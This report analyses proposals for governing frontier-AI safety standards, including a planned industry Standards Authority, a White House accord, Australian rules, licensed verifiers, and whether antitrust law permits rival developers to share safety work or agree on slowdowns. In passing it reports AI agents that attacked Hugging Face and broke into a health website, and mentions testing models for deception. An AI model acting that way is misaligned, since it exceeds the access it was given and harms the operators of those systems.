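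None of these systems came under one company's control the way Perspective did. The closest was probably UL, which tested against its own standards and had few rivals until the government let others in. King and Lenox suggest that a large company such as Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would support Responsible Care even if others did nothing. It might also hope to spread its own technology through the programme. In most of these industries, though, the bigger danger was that the shared system would be too weak to control anyone.

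## Who should run a common safety standard for the leading AI developers?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It could be as weak as the early Responsible Care programme, which companies could join without changing much, or it could become so important that the three companies effectively decide how their competitors may sell AI. The outcome depends largely on who can join, who writes the tests and who can overrule the results, and the companies have settled little of this.

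### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

The plan grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokers under government supervision. It would work like this:

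1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that scores above the threshold counts as "frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where security is at stake.
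4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for selling the model in the United States.

The industry would pay most of the cost of the body that runs the standard. At first the body would consult the developers on its tests, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

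TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States.

Developers also had a practical reason to want a standards body, since a company can plan for a published test with a 30-day review much more easily than for an unexplained refusal. About a month earlier, the US government had shut down Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases based on criteria it had not specified.

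Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed AI watchdog running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The White House drafted an executive order to create a similar body. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. So the three companies went ahead with a private version, still modeled on FINRA but without government supervision.

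### What the companies have and haven't decided

The same account lists four tasks for the Standards Authority. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors.

The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing, but the working group had not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre lacked the resources to keep up, and wanted the authority to add tests to the ones the centre already runs. The group had not decided how the authority and the centre would divide the work, or who could join. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round, but the authority could cover them later if their models became capable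 enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were candidates for scientific adviser. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

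As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced that the authority exists. Reports of a formal launch in October are poorly sourced, so it is safer to treat the authority as a plan. Amodei, whose company would be a founder, has written that only a law can make every developer comply.

### What FINRA has that a private body would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by member fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets.

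FINRA's power comes from two features of federal law. First, a broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends its business. Second, a public agency, the SEC, can overrule FINRA. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, normally after public comment, and a member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024, an appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably can't expel a member until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

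Three companies can't create either feature by signing an agreement. Suppose a member of the Standards Authority fails a test, and fixing the problem would delay a product by three months. If the product earns $100 million a month, the delay would cost the member $300 million. The member can resign and release the product anyway, so it has a commercial reason to stay only if membership is worth more than that to it.

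Large customers, insurers or state laws could make membership worth that much by requiring the authority's approval. That would solve the problem that ruined the early Responsible Care programme. But a company that the authority refused to certify would lose those same customers and have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to, so the pressure that keeps members in line would also give a private authority's founders power over outsiders.

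FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually displease one without putting much of its funding at risk. If three companies each paid a third of the authority's $90 million budget, any one of them could take away $30 million by leaving, which would make it hard for the authority to fail that company's next model.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on its design. The companies have since dropped the most important design feature, government oversight, though they may add it back if the White House or Congress agrees.

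### What the critics object to

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has used the phrase "moat digging", a moat being anything that keeps competitors away from a company's customers. Another critic is Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which sells models in competition with all three founders. If the plan went ahead, Cohere might have to meet standards that they wrote.

David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs applies here too. If an assessment costs $2 million per model, a large developer with three models pays $6 million, which it can easily afford. A smaller company with 50 custom models for different customers pays $100 million, which may be more than it earns from them.

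Hassabis answers that the smaller company would pay nothing, because its models would fall below the threshold. This is a good answer while the threshold stays high. But AI is getting cheaper to build, and in a few years a small company may be able to make a model as capable as today's best. The authority could raise the threshold to keep up with the leaders, but then small companies would remain exempt even when their models are dangerous. If it instead keeps the threshold where the danger begins, more and more small companies will have to pay. There is a safety argument for either choice, but the founders would have a commercial interest in the second.

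Zuckerberg's preference for self-regulation rules out both a government body and a private one, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Leaving safety to each company would avoid giving the private body's three founders any power over Meta, but outsiders would have to rely on Meta's own judgment unless a court or a customer intervened.

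Some advocates of open-weight models deny that restricting access makes AI safer. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, according to TechCentral. If more people can examine a model, more people can find its flaws and build defences.

A standard could also exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical problems found after release. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own computers, but the maker of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A strict rule requiring such fixes would therefore ban open-weight models. A ban might be justified for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but a competitor that sells access to closed models shouldn't make that decision.

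Hassabis also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Threatening to keep a model off the US market works well against a company that sells subscriptions there, but much less well if anyone can download the model for free.

Other critics worry more that the authority would be too lenient. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation inadequate for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies helped to found, said that companies and officials sometimes set up a new organisation merely as a response to public worry.

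### How the developers reply

The three companies can fairly point out that they asked for government oversight first. The White House failed to agree on it and told them to start without it. OpenAI has kept asking the government to set formal standards, and on 30 November Amodei proposed principles for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban one that was too dangerous. A company that only wanted to look responsible could propose much less.

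In his July proposal, Hassabis also tried to answer the charge of favouritism in advance. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and TechCentral reports that the independent experts would have a majority. Any organisation whose model met the benchmarks could become a recognised frontier laboratory. It isn't clear that the private version would include these terms.

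The argument against Zuckerberg is that one company's caution doesn't protect anyone from another company's model. This weakest-link problem is a good reason for common rules, but it doesn't show that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic should write them.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. People had usually assumed that governments imposed regulation on industries to protect the public. As an example, Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

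Capture can happen in a democracy because a few companies each gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $3 each and moves the money to three companies. Each company gains $100 million, enough to pay many lobbyists to defend the rule, while each customer loses too little to spend a day fighting it.

Stigler was writing about public regulators, so making the Standards Authority a government agency wouldn't remove the danger of capture. But its officials would have to answer to courts and voters as well as to the companies. A private body owned by its members is under their control from the start, so they don't need to capture it.

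But the theory can explain too much. A critic can say that companies who oppose a rule are protecting their profits, and that those who support it are trying to hurt competitors. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To show capture, a critic has to say what rule would serve the public, then show that the actual rule moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move.

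By that test, nobody can say that the three companies have captured the Standards Authority, because it has no rules yet. Once it does, several kinds of evidence would help show whether they have.

The easiest test of an authority's credibility is whether its rules ever work against its founders. An authority that had delayed one of Google's releases would be more credible than one that had only ever failed outsiders' models. In Anthropic's favour, it recently postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. But it did this eleven days after raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it could afford the delay better than most competitors. A company can also be sincere about safety and still prefer rules that suit it.

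The requirements of a safety rule are better evidence of whether it shuts out competitors than anyone's motives are. Suppose two rules appear to prevent the same amount of misuse. One requires developers to show that a model resists a set of attacks, which costs each of them about $2 million. The other requires a round-the-clock monitoring team, which costs $20 million. If the founding developers already have such teams and choose the second rule, they have to explain what the extra $18 million buys. They have an explanation if experts with no stake in the industry agree that monitoring catches attacks the test misses. Otherwise, the rule looks like a way to keep competitors out.

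Finally, it would help to see whether the authority drops or replaces tests that turn out to be useless. A body that cares about safety should do so, but one that mainly wants to keep competitors out would have little reason to, because a useless test costs competitors just as much as a useful one.

### Three companies instead of one

If the Standards Authority did come under private control, three companies would probably control it together. In some ways, that is better than control by one company. Google is unlikely to accept a test that makes Anthropic's models look safer than they are, and each founding company has engineers who could spot such a trick.

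The founders would check each other much less where their interests agree. All three would gain if it became harder for a fourth company to catch up, and they might prefer to keep incident reports confidential for longer. A smaller developer would then be subject to a single decision by all its largest competitors, none of them trying to win it as a customer.

A board with an independent majority would help only if someone other than the founders chose that majority. On an eleven-member board with six independent experts and three seats for the founders, the experts could always outvote the founders. But if the founders pick the experts and decide whether to reappoint them, the experts have a reason to avoid outvoting them too often. Most of FINRA's board members come from outside the industry, and the SEC still has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

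### The White House accord

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The signatories included the two companies whose leaders had opposed new regulation, probably because the accord calls for each company to supervise itself.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines the administration and the companies discussed on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce a process to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

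Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that oversees the accord. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. But neither can enforce a voluntary promise on its own, though the FTC might have a case if a company misled its customers about keeping one. Ferguson, who runs the FTC, also leads the task force's committee on law enforcement. In mid-October, the White House set up the task force for 120 days, so unless it is extended, it will end about two weeks after the last of these deadlines.

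The accord gives no company power over its competitors, which is its main advantage over the Standards Authority. Its weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. Six auditors could use six different definitions of a safe model, and buyers would have no way to compare them.

### A public regulator

Australia plans to have its government run the standard. Under the rules it announced in November, frontier AI companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. The law firm Piper Alderman says a new regulator could enforce these rules with "significant penalties", drawing on the technical knowledge of the existing Australian AI Safety Institute.

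The Australian government had a good example of why voluntary reporting wasn't enough. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when OpenAI finally told the government about an agent that had got into a health website, it wrote to a general email address that somebody checked once a day.

A parliamentary committee has since added some detail to the plan. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. It also recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to punish the company that made them, although regulators could still investigate on their own. American pilots have a similar protection when they report mistakes. Parliament would still have to pass a law to put these recommendations into effect.

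A public regulator has no competing product to sell, and companies can challenge it in court. But most of the leading developers train their models abroad, where Australian inspectors can't easily go. The committee suggests that these companies could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would avoid repeated work, though Australia would depend on the quality of other countries' testing. Australia is also a fairly small market, and a developer that found the rules too strict could leave.

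### Government testing centres

A government can also test models without regulating them. The US Commerce Department's centre for this work recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform.

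Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics worry that the administration could soften its findings to please the industry. So a testing centre can lose its independence even if no company controls it, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the centre publishes its findings.

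Testing centres of this kind also depend on companies to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, could decline to give the British institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. A law could require access, but the centre would then be part of a regulator.

### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a mix of public and private control. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell, wrote it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must almost never help with a biological attack, and license several private organisations to work out how to achieve and check it. Every developer would have to hire one of these organisations, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. Clark has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but the proposal would give his company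 less power than the Standards Authority would.

Competition should push the verifiers to find better and cheaper tests, but it could also push them to be lenient, because the developer chooses which one to pay. If each of three verifiers independently has a 30% chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer that can try all three has about a 66% chance of getting it through. Banks had a similar choice before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies. A government could prevent this by assigning the verifiers itself, or by making developers disclose every failed attempt.

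Two California bills took up parts of the idea. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers a reason to apply, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence.

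Illinois has gone further than either bill. It will have annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California's existing law, SB 53, also makes large developers report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way the state carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond California.

### Comparing the options

| Arrangement | Who writes the tests? | Who pays? | Who can be shut out? | Who can overrule it? |
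|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, as planned | Undecided; probably the authority and outside testers | Probably the member companies | Companies and auditors it doesn't accept | Nobody outside it, except the courts |
| Hassabis's July proposal | The body, at first with the developers | Mostly the industry | Eventually, any frontier model that fails | The federal government |
| White House accord | Each company and its auditor | Each company | Nobody from selling AI | Each company's board |
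| Australia's plan | The regulator and its institute, with independent evaluators | Not announced | Possibly companies that refuse to comply | Parliament and the courts |
| US testing centre | The centre | Taxpayers | Nobody | The administration |
| Licensed verifiers | Competing private organisations | Developers | Verifiers without a licence, and models that fail | The government that grants the licences |

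Licensed verifiers under a public regulator probably leave the least power with any one company. The regulator decides what counts as safe, several organisations can do the testing, and a developer that thinks one tester is unfair can ask for another. Amodei's proposal for a federal law allows for something like this. But the system needs an agency that can tell when a verifier is being lenient, and to fill that role the American testing centre would need a permanent director and far more than $10 million a year.

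Congress may take years to pass such a law, and some of the Standards Authority's work is useful in the meantime. A common format for incident reports would help every developer and give the founders little power over anyone. Of the Authority's tasks, certifying auditors is the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the weakest claim to run themselves, because whoever does it decides who can audit the whole industry.

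## Does competition law let rival developers share safety work?

American competition law probably lets rival developers share most kinds of safety work, including common tests and warnings about attacks. The legal risk grows when they decide together who may sell AI, and is greatest when they agree to slow down.

### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, the ban would cover almost any contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

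Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects. These per se violations include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or produce less, when the only purpose is to limit competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight expects a court to treat a joint promise to slow down very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule.

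A good cause doesn't by itself excuse an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, which judges can't overrule. Even under the rule of reason, then, companies would be wise to show that a safety agreement helps competition as well as the public. A shared safety test helps competition by letting customers compare models, but it is harder to see how an agreement to release fewer models would.

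### Joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it by the rule of reason. Companies that lose an antitrust suit normally pay three times the damage they caused, but those that notify the government of a joint project within 90 days pay only the actual damage.

Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, so it wouldn't cover a promise to slow down. In 2004 Congress extended the act to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance the interests of those affected and let them appeal, so a standards authority that kept out most developers might not be covered.

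Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on new ones in early 2026. They had not issued a replacement by that summer, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central.

The European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is harmful enough to competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove any effect, much as in an American per se case. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Joint research between competitors is normally safe if their combined market share is at most 25%, but the leading AI developers may well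 exceed that. An American waiver would have no force in Europe, where the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

### Five kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

This ranking rests on older cases from other industries, and the details of an arrangement could move it up or down.

1. Sharing technical threat data. A warning about a new way to get around a model's safeguards contains nothing about prices or plans, and it lets every recipient improve its product. The risk rises if the warning also describes an unreleased model or its launch date.
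2. Agreeing on test methods. Each company still decides what to release, and customers can compare the results. But members can rig a standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws still applied to them.
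3. Accrediting auditors. Customers save the trouble of checking each auditor, but a rejected auditor may lose its whole market. In a similar case, officials of an engineering society wrote a letter suggesting that a new boiler safety device was dangerous. One of them worked for the leading maker of such devices, whose salesmen then showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.
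4. Shutting out non-members. Courts are more likely to condemn this outright if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Project Glasswing, for example, gives the members of an Anthropic consortium exclusive access to a powerful model for finding flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central cites an analysis arguing that this could violate Section 1. The members could reply that wider access would help criminals.
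5. Agreeing to delay models. This looks most like an agreement to produce less, and the engineers' case suggests that a safety motive won't save it.

### The car makers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars. American car makers responded with a joint research programme, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents with each other for free. The agreement sounds like a model for AI safety, since no company could keep a useful invention from the rest.

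In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the car industry's trade association and the four largest car makers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and to install new devices only on a date that suited them all. According to the complaint, they could have fitted a device for engine fumes nationwide on their 1962 models, and at least some of them were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963.

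The department also alleged that in early 1964 the companies agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until their 1967 models. That June, California approved four devices made by outside firms, so the state could require controls a year earlier. The car makers then managed to equip their 1966 models with controls of their own.

The companies denied wrongdoing and settled within the year. They promised to license their existing pollution-control patents to anyone for free and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. There was no trial, so no court decided whether they had held the technology back.

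If the allegations were true, the car makers' agreement on a common installation date did more damage than their shared patents. A car maker that moved first would have shown regulators what was possible, and the agreement protected the others from that risk. An AI standards body could do similar damage if its members agreed on which safeguards were feasible and promised not to go further alone. California learned from firms outside the group that exhaust controls were feasible, which is a good reason to keep outsiders in the market.

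### The European emissions case

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss this technology. The European Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and had shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company could therefore be confident that the others wouldn't try to sell a much cleaner car.

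In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before punished companies for a cartel that only limited technical development, without fixing prices or sharing markets. Volkswagen objected that nobody had carried out what the engineers discussed, so customers had lost nothing. BMW denied that the talks had affected its cars.

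The Commission told the companies that they could standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop software to control the dose. The companies broke the law by agreeing not to compete to be cleaner than the emissions rules required. Likewise, AI developers would take much less legal risk by agreeing on a minimum set of safeguards than by agreeing not to exceed it.

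Supporters of an AI slowdown can fairly object that the car makers in both cases allegedly held back a safety technology, while AI developers would hold back a dangerous product. The likely effects on the public are very different, but the legal form is the same because competitors agree not to improve their products as fast as they could.

### Do AI companies need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. The first is to place outside evaluators inside each company, which needs no agreement between competitors. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computer systems by itself might have to pass safety checks before its developer trained it further. The third is to extend coordination to other governments.

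Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised antitrust problems. He asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, NDTV Profit reported.

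The two companies may disagree less than it seems. OpenAI can reasonably share incident reports and tests without a waiver, but agreeing to limit how much computing power each company uses for training would be far riskier.

Officials from both parties have been sceptical of an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made his "moat digging" remark about requests for one and said he would be "deeply suspicious" of them. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under Joe Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks current law leaves enough room for safety work, and he offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. It also reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no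 exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, and the department replies in a business review letter. One of the experts warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' request "a ruse".

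*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues for legislation so that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate work. This is a fair concern even if Kanter is right about the law. A company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a suit as well as the odds of winning it, and an official's assurance doesn't stop customers from suing. Schnabel isn't neutral, since he heads an institute that endorsed the bill the paper supports.

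### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

Woodward's model is a statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. Companies had worried that they might break the law by warning competitors about computer attacks. The agencies replied that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The information is technical, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. It helps companies protect their networks and reveals little about their prices, costs, customers or plans.

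Much AI threat data fits this description, probably including most of the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange. The comparison no longer holds when companies discuss what their next models can do, when to release them or how fast to develop them. A report on a failure in an unreleased model can reveal some of this information, and the comparison with airlines was also weakest for such reports.

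The statement also explained only what the two agencies were likely to challenge. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, although a court might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats the following year, which suggests that guidance alone hadn't satisfied everyone.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a similar exemption for AI in July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks such as the theft of models by China, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control. It would protect two kinds of conduct:

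- Companies could exchange information or help about such a risk, in good faith and solely for security.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, solely to reduce such a risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

The second provision makes the bill much broader than a law on sharing threat information. Companies would have to give notice but wouldn't need approval. In court, they would have to prove that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be hard, because a delay usually has commercial benefits too. If three companies each saved $300 million in computing costs by putting off a training run, a plaintiff could argue that they did it for the money.

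*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) lists price-fixing and boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal, but the bill explicitly bans using the exemption for them only in its provision on sharing information. Suppose the largest developers agreed not to let a smaller competitor use their models until it passed their safety test. They could call this a limit on the use of AI, and the competitor would have to rely on the "solely" requirement to defeat that argument. The bill would also keep the notices from the public, so the competitor might not know about the agreement. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase security risks overall, but that standard doesn't address whether the agreement unfairly kept out competitors.

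Google and several AI safety groups have endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The protection would cover agreements made through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

The proposed antitrust exemption had not become law by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, and an unnamed source told reporters in September that the Banks-Schiff bill was part of it. Lawmakers were still arguing over what else to put in the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it isn't clear whether the exemption will survive. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, *The 2026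 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) called the whole bill's future uncertain. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the companies formed an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They say slower progress makes a subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini worth less.

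The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

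The suit was at its earliest stage in late September, with no ruling on its merits or on whether the four subscribers can represent other users. They first have to show that the companies had an agreement. Competitors may support the same idea, and even act alike, without having promised each other anything. OpenAI had its own reason to slow down, having already paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Messages between the companies that set out who would delay what would make the case much stronger. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost. If a company postponed a better model by three months, they would have to estimate how much less a $20 subscription was worth without it.

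Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing to join a coordinated slowdown, competition and liability, closely match the plaintiffs' argument. Those reasons support the claim that companies can be safe without an agreement, and his refusal helps explain why Meta isn't a defendant. But his refusal doesn't prove that the other four agreed on anything. It might even help their defence, because subscribers who want faster progress can switch to Meta, which makes it harder for the four to hold back the whole market.

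### What the law obstructs and what it protects

Competition law mainly obstructs agreements on when to train or release models. It may also discourage cautious companies from sharing details of failures in unreleased models, which are some of the most useful warnings they could give each other. It does little to stop developers from publishing research, pooling technical threat data or building common tests.

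Competition law protects a shared safety layer from capture when several companies run it together. If the founders of a standards body refused to accredit an auditor or kept out a smaller developer, the outsider could sue for three times its losses. That gives the founders a reason to publish their criteria and apply them fairly. But the protection is slow and uncertain, as the Rambus case showed, and a small company may go out of business before it benefits.

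The law offers much less protection when one company owns the layer. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. To win a monopolisation case, a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improper means. Google could therefore close Perspective on its own, and OpenAI takes less legal risk by choosing Daybreak's members alone than it would by choosing them with Google and Anthropic. Officials can challenge a purchase that would reduce competition, which is why Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face has drawn their attention, but they have less power over a tool that a company built itself. Because the rules are stricter for groups than for single owners, developers may be more inclined to let one company run the layer.

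A waiver limited to technical threat data would do little harm, because such sharing is probably legal already. A waiver that also covered delays and exclusion would remove the protection that outsiders need most. Developers that want everyone to slow down would be safer asking Congress to require it, which the law lets them do together.

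## What rules would keep a shared safety layer open?

Competition law does little about a company that runs a shared system alone, so users need protection that they can arrange themselves, preferably before they depend on the system. Six rules would help:

1. The licence is irrevocable and comes with a promise not to enforce patents.
2. A neutral organisation owns the name and the servers.
3. Several funders pay, with a limit on each one's share.
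4. No company or group of companies can dominate the votes.
5. Users can take their data elsewhere, and other systems can use the same interface (the agreed format in which programs exchange requests and answers).
6. Everyone gets access on equal terms.

### How much users will put up with

Suppose ten developers share a benchmark and could move to a rival that is exactly as good, at a cost of 4 each. Each gets 19 from the old benchmark, with 10 from its quality and 9 from the other users. A developer that moved alone would get 10 from the rival's quality and pay 4 to move, which leaves 6. It would therefore tolerate a fee of up to 13 for the old benchmark.

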